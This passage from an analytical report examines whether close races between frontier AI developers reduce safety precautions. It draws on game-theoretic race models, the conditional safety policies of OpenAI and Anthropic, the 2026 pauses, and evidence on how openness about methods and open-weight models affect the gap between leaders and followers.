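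If a disaster harmed outsiders and the developer kept its prize, the developer would have no selfish reason to be careful, so both close and uneven races would be dangerous. But developers may also care about the public for its own sake. Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that a disaster would destroy, and they note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

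### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The most direct evidence that rivals affect precautions comes from the developers themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* for handling dangerous capabilities. The company does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has reduced the risks enough, and a model with a "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. But OpenAI added that it may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

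This clause depends on how careful a rival is, not on the capability gap, so a developer far ahead of a careless rival could use it just as one level with that rival could. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players similarly tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The condition about overall risk limits how far OpenAI could lower its safety standards in response to a rival, at least if the company applies it strictly, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

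Anthropic does mention the gap in its February 2026 policy. The company had previously promised to pause if its protections fell behind, whatever others did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

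An appendix gives three situations in which Anthropic makes commitments about its most capable future models.

| What Anthropic believes about its rivals | What it commits to do |
| --- | --- |
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
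| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they are safe | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| One competitor has a clearly better protection, at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitment to delay while ahead is very close to the 2013 result, since it obliges Anthropic to give up speed for safety only while it is ahead. The commitment in the second row fits a different kind of model, in which rivals hold back because the others do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. The table has no commitment to delay for a developer that is level with a careless rival, which is the case that people who worry about close races have in mind. Anthropic could still choose to pause in that case, and its policy has stated explicitly since April 2026 that it remains free to do so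 whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic 2026).

The commitment to delay while ahead may rarely apply. It requires clear evidence of a significant lead, and Epoch's scores for the two leading companies were a third of a point apart. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in.

These policies are better evidence than a model, but they have weaknesses. A company that wants to move faster for commercial reasons has an interest in blaming its competitors, and it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise with a two-year lead. A company may also act differently from its written policy. Still, the documents show that two leading developers treat their rivals' behaviour as a legitimate reason to change their own precautions. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similarly suggested that no single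 company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

There is less evidence about developers' conduct. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The timing fits the claim about close races, because OpenAI had a long lead after releasing GPT-4 and has had only short ones since. But the company was also introducing automated tests, which do the same amount of checking in less time, and releasing models more often. The shorter reviews could be due to competition, better tools or both, and only the first would support the claim.

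### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are the strongest evidence on the other side. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is nearly as long as the median model's stay at the top of Epoch's index, so a company that waits that long could lose its place. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two level rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%, a loss that a worried company could accept.

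Both companies paused even though each had a strong rival level with it or close behind. This is hard to reconcile with the most extreme version of the 2013 model, in which luck plays no part and two evenly matched enemies take no precautions. It fits the versions in which luck matters, the rivals are not bitter enemies, or a disaster is worse than losing. Even in those versions, a longer lead might have made both companies more careful, so the pauses don't refute the claim that a level playing field makes racers cut more safety corners.

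OpenAI's pause was also a response to an accident. An accident can suddenly raise a company's estimate of the danger, without changing the gap, so much that racing is no longer an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A close race might even cause both the accident and the pause, if the pressure leads a company to check too little beforehand and then to stop when something goes wrong. Such a pause shows that the company reacts to danger it has seen, but it is weaker evidence about the precautions that would have prevented the accident.

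Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the simple version of the claim, because by Amodei's account no incident caused it. Several leaders of rival companies supported his call for pacing, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. A company that expects its rivals to follow has a reason to go first, which Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for, but a company that expects them to continue does not.

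Events since then have given the companies little reason for such an expectation. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and leaves each company free to choose its speed. In Gan's model it therefore doesn't slow the race, though its audits can lower the risk if they lead companies to do more safety work. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so they would still have to guess how careful their rivals were, and both companies' policies depend on that information.

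### What would test the claim

Simple models can help people who disagree about close races find out whether they disagree about luck, enmity or the harm from a disaster, but their percentages are not forecasts. Gan calls its numbers an illustrative scenario. If the race to AI that surpasses human experts lasted less than about 13 months, or if the risk of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no value for the worth of a head start would make the developers in the model choose the level of research that Gan assumes. A model this sensitive to its assumptions can show that a mechanism is possible but not how strong it is.

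The company policies and news reports don't settle that either, because none of them relates a measured capability gap to a measured amount of safety work across several developers. A study could try to do this, using Epoch's scores as a rough measure of the gap at each date. Safety work is harder to measure, but reasonable starting points would be the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and the number of outside testers with access. Anthropic has committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and OpenAI plans to release reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model.

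The main difficulty would be that the gap and the precautions affect each other. If a company tests for longer, it releases later and so looks further behind, which could make laggards appear more careful than they are. Researchers would need something that changed the gap suddenly for reasons unrelated to the safety decisions of the company they were studying, perhaps an unexpectedly strong release by a rival. If competition matters as the 2013 model predicts, a company that was comfortably ahead should then shorten the testing of its next model, and a company that was already far behind should change much less. With only a handful of leading developers and perhaps a few surprises a year, collecting enough cases would take some time.

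## Whether openness about methods levels the field

Developers can change the gap between them through what they publish. When a leader explains how it trained its best model, a laggard can use the method without paying for the failed experiments behind it. People who want leaders to keep such methods secret think that publication helps laggards catch up and that a leader with a smaller lead takes less care. Either claim could be wrong, since a laggard may not have the chips to use the method, and a smaller gap does not make every race more dangerous.

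The 2013 finding that information can be dangerous concerns what teams know about one another's capabilities. A developer can publish its methods and still hide its capabilities, so the finding does not settle the question. In the 2013 model, sharing methods can matter only by changing the gap between teams, their enmity, or how much precautions slow a team down.

### How openness could leave less room for care

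Nick Bostrom, who developed the 2013 model with Armstrong and Shulman, considers openness about methods in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If developers released their source code and published their algorithms and ideas as soon as they could, rivals would differ mainly in computing power and data. He expects this openness to leave more developers with nearly the best AI when somebody is about to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

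A short lead would be a problem if some safety work can start only when the system is nearly finished. In Bostrom's example, designing, building and testing the controls takes six months after the AI works. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose first place by doing it, possibly to a less careful rival. He sees a similar problem if a safe AI performs worse, for instance by running a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept that for a while and use the time to find better controls or reach an agreement with the others.

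Bostrom also worries that with enough developers near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of being that reckless (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be 19% with two developers, 41% with five and 65% with ten. This risk would remain even if all the others became more careful.

Bostrom calls his analysis tentative and thinks the drawbacks of openness depend on timing. If superintelligence is still far off, the ideas that developers publish now would have spread by the final stage anyway, so a developer could publish freely at first and stop later. But this early openness does little to reassure rivals that the developer will share the eventual benefits, because they know it can stop publishing. OpenAI, which Bostrom describes as having openness built into its brand, did become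 more secretive. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

### Sharing can also lower the stakes

A developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to put speed ahead of safety. For this reason, Bostrom thinks a binding commitment to share could make developers more careful, and Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. Some of the enmity in an AI race probably comes from fear of what the winner would do with its power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, notes that many people fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands, and that AI safety researchers disagree about openness.

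The 2013 formula shows how these effects could cancel out. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity. If each unit of safety reduces capability by k units, the gap is instead divided by the product of k and enmity. The table starts from a gap of 0.4.

| What the developers share | Gap | Enmity | Slowdown from precautions (k) | Leader's safety level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
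| Nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Methods, which halves the gap | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Methods, which also halves enmity | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Methods and safety techniques | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Safety techniques only | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If sharing methods halves the gap and changes nothing else, the leader is half as careful, but if it also halves enmity, the leader is as careful as before. Nobody knows whether publishing a method lowers enmity by nearly that much. Such a drop seems more plausible between companies that already hire each other's staff than between two states that each see the other's success as a military threat. A state might also lower enmity without publishing anything, by promising to share the profits.

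The last row supports Bostrom's view that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal much else. A technique that makes testing quicker helps every developer that uses it and need not bring a laggard closer to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an exception, in which a partial improvement in safety can persuade states to use a technology they had been avoiding. Some safety techniques also improve capabilities. For example, a better way to make a model follow instructions may be useful for safety but also improves the product, so publishing it could narrow the gap between developers.

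Openness can improve safety work as well as spread it. Bostrom thinks outsiders may be especially useful for safety work, because developers can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about how capable it is. Outsiders may also care more about the public and less about winning. But he expects general openness to speed up capability research more than safety research, since safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway.

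### Who publishes and who gains

Sharing methods narrows the gap only if the laggard gains more than the leader. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9 and the laggard's is 0.5. If the leader publishes a method it already uses, and this raises the laggard to 0.7, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If a university publishes a method that is new to both and adds 0.2 to each, their capabilities become 1.1 and 0.7, and the gap is still 0.4. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level also stays at 0.4.

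Many of the developers who release the most are behind, and their publications can widen the gap if the leader adopts their methods while keeping its own private. Their openness probably brings these developers closer to one another and helps new ones join them, without doing much to reduce the leader's margin.

A method that everybody adopts may still help some developers more than others. If it makes each chip 50% more useful, a developer with ten times as many chips as a rival gets ten times as much extra computing power. Whether this widens the capability gap depends on how quickly the returns to computing power diminish.

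### How far behind the followers are

The best available way to measure catching up is to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such comparisons. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the difference in cyberattack skills.

| What the evaluators compared | Measured by | Months behind |
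| --- | --- | --- |
| Open and closed models, general index, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Open and closed models, general index, from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Open and closed models, cyber skills, with a June 2026 open model | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | about 7 |
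| Chinese and American models, general index, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |

The followers have stayed within months of the leaders, but the figures do not show a steady narrowing. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) points out that the general lag grew slightly between Epoch AI's two estimates, though a one-month difference is too small to conclude much from. AISI's earlier tests had put the cyber lag at 6 to 10 months.

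These lags are weak evidence about the effect of publishing, because the closed developers reveal little about how they train their models. The followers have kept up anyway, either by learning the methods in other ways or by finding equivalents themselves. In both cases, more secrecy by the leading developers might achieve less than its supporters hope.

### Methods that spread quickly

The most important published method is probably the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's leading language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. Google did not keep its lead in language models. But it published the design before these models were valuable products, when Bostrom expects developers to lose the least by being open.

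The spread of reasoning models is closer to the present race. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on how it trained the model. Epoch AI describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI's secrecy did not stop a rival from building a reasoning model within months, and DeepSeek's paper gave every other developer a method to work from.

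Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, doubt that R1 had caught up in practice, since they say nobody used it for economically valuable work. They rate two open models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, higher, and say these can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Distillation makes it hard to tell how much publication helps laggards catch up, because a laggard can learn from a product without knowing how its developer made it. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American ones, but this estimate also covers distillation and theft, so publication accounts for only part of the difference, and how much is unknown. A leader that wanted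 to protect its lead might do more by limiting suspicious use of its products than by publishing less.

A follower that relies on copying is also less of a threat than its lag suggests. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind runs out of things to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. That leader could do Bostrom's six months of control work and still be ahead.

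### What published methods leave unequal

Computing power is the main obstacle for a laggard that knows what to do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. A developer with less computing power can run fewer experiments, so it has more trouble finding unpublished improvements.

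Good methods can make up for much of a shortage of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 trillion trillion calculations to train, about a quarter of what GPT-4 took, yet it scores 148 on the general index to GPT-4's 126. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months before Kimi, scores 150 and may have taken eleven times as much computing power, though Epoch AI marks that estimate as speculative. The comparison leaves out the computing power used for failed experiments and for any stronger model whose outputs helped in training.

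Other advantages are harder to copy from a paper. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so the index may understate the gap. It also argues that access to real uses of AI has become more important for further progress. Choi and colleagues describe how such access can reinforce a lead, since customers' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, and the better model attracts more customers. They also cite economists who think this advantage may be small where rivals can get the same data or learning soon levels off. A company with the best private model can also use it to build the next one faster.

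Published methods therefore tend to help a laggard catch up only partly. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, that can leave bitter rivals at the worst distance from each other, but in the 2013 model a laggard that partly catches up does less damage than one that draws level. Anyone who argues for secrecy because closeness is dangerous has to decide whether it is meant to stop laggards from partly catching up or from drawing level.

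Openness might also change how much luck matters, which could change the danger of a close race even if the gap between developers stayed the same. Bostrom points out that a small group is more likely to find a crucial algorithm by itself than to gain control of most of the world's computing power. If everyone shares algorithms, computing power matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be more decisive when progress comes from running known algorithms on more chips, and under their model evenly matched rivals would then be less careful. But if developers have plenty of chips and lack only one last idea, openness gives many small groups a chance to find it, and luck matters more.

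### Similar technology and early release

Sharing methods makes developers' AIs more alike as well as closer in capability. Similar AIs tend to be safe or unsafe together. In Choi and colleagues' model, this makes competition more likely to push two equally capable firms to release too early, at least when private tests are reliable.

An example with made-up numbers, calculated from their formulas, shows how much similarity can matter. Each firm's AI has a 70% chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, a firm with a safe AI earns 100 if it has the market to itself, and two firms with safe AIs split the 100. A firm that releases an unsafe AI loses 50, or 25 if both firms release at once, and then withdraws it. A firm that waits learns from its tests whether its AI is safe. A firm that releases a safe AI first keeps 75% of the market if its rival joins later. The table gives one firm's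 expected profit over both periods.

| Similarity of the two AIs | Both wait | Only this firm releases early | Only its rival does | Both release early | What the firms do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (0) | 25.5 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 | Both wait |
| Moderate (0.5) | 20.3 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 17.8 | Both wait or both release |
| Complete (1) | 15.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | Both release |

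A head start is valuable only if both AIs turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival never gets past its tests. When the two AIs have nothing in common, both are safe only 9% of the time, and an early release isn't worth the risk. When they are identical, both are safe 30% of the time, so each firm would rather release early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited. In the middle row, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

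The capability gap is zero in every row, so the result is not evidence that closeness is dangerous. Two equally capable developers could use very different methods, and a laggard that copied the leader's methods could have all the same flaws and still be far behind. Bostrom also expects open development to make AI systems more alike, and warns that they might then all have the same flaw in their controls. Publishing methods could therefore increase the pressure to release early by making systems more similar, even if the laggard never caught up.

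Choi and colleagues nevertheless suggest public support for open-source and open-weight AI, because cheap alternatives reduce the advantage of being first. In the example, if the first firm kept only 55% of the market instead of 75%, both firms would wait even with identical AIs. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that more of them can try different approaches.
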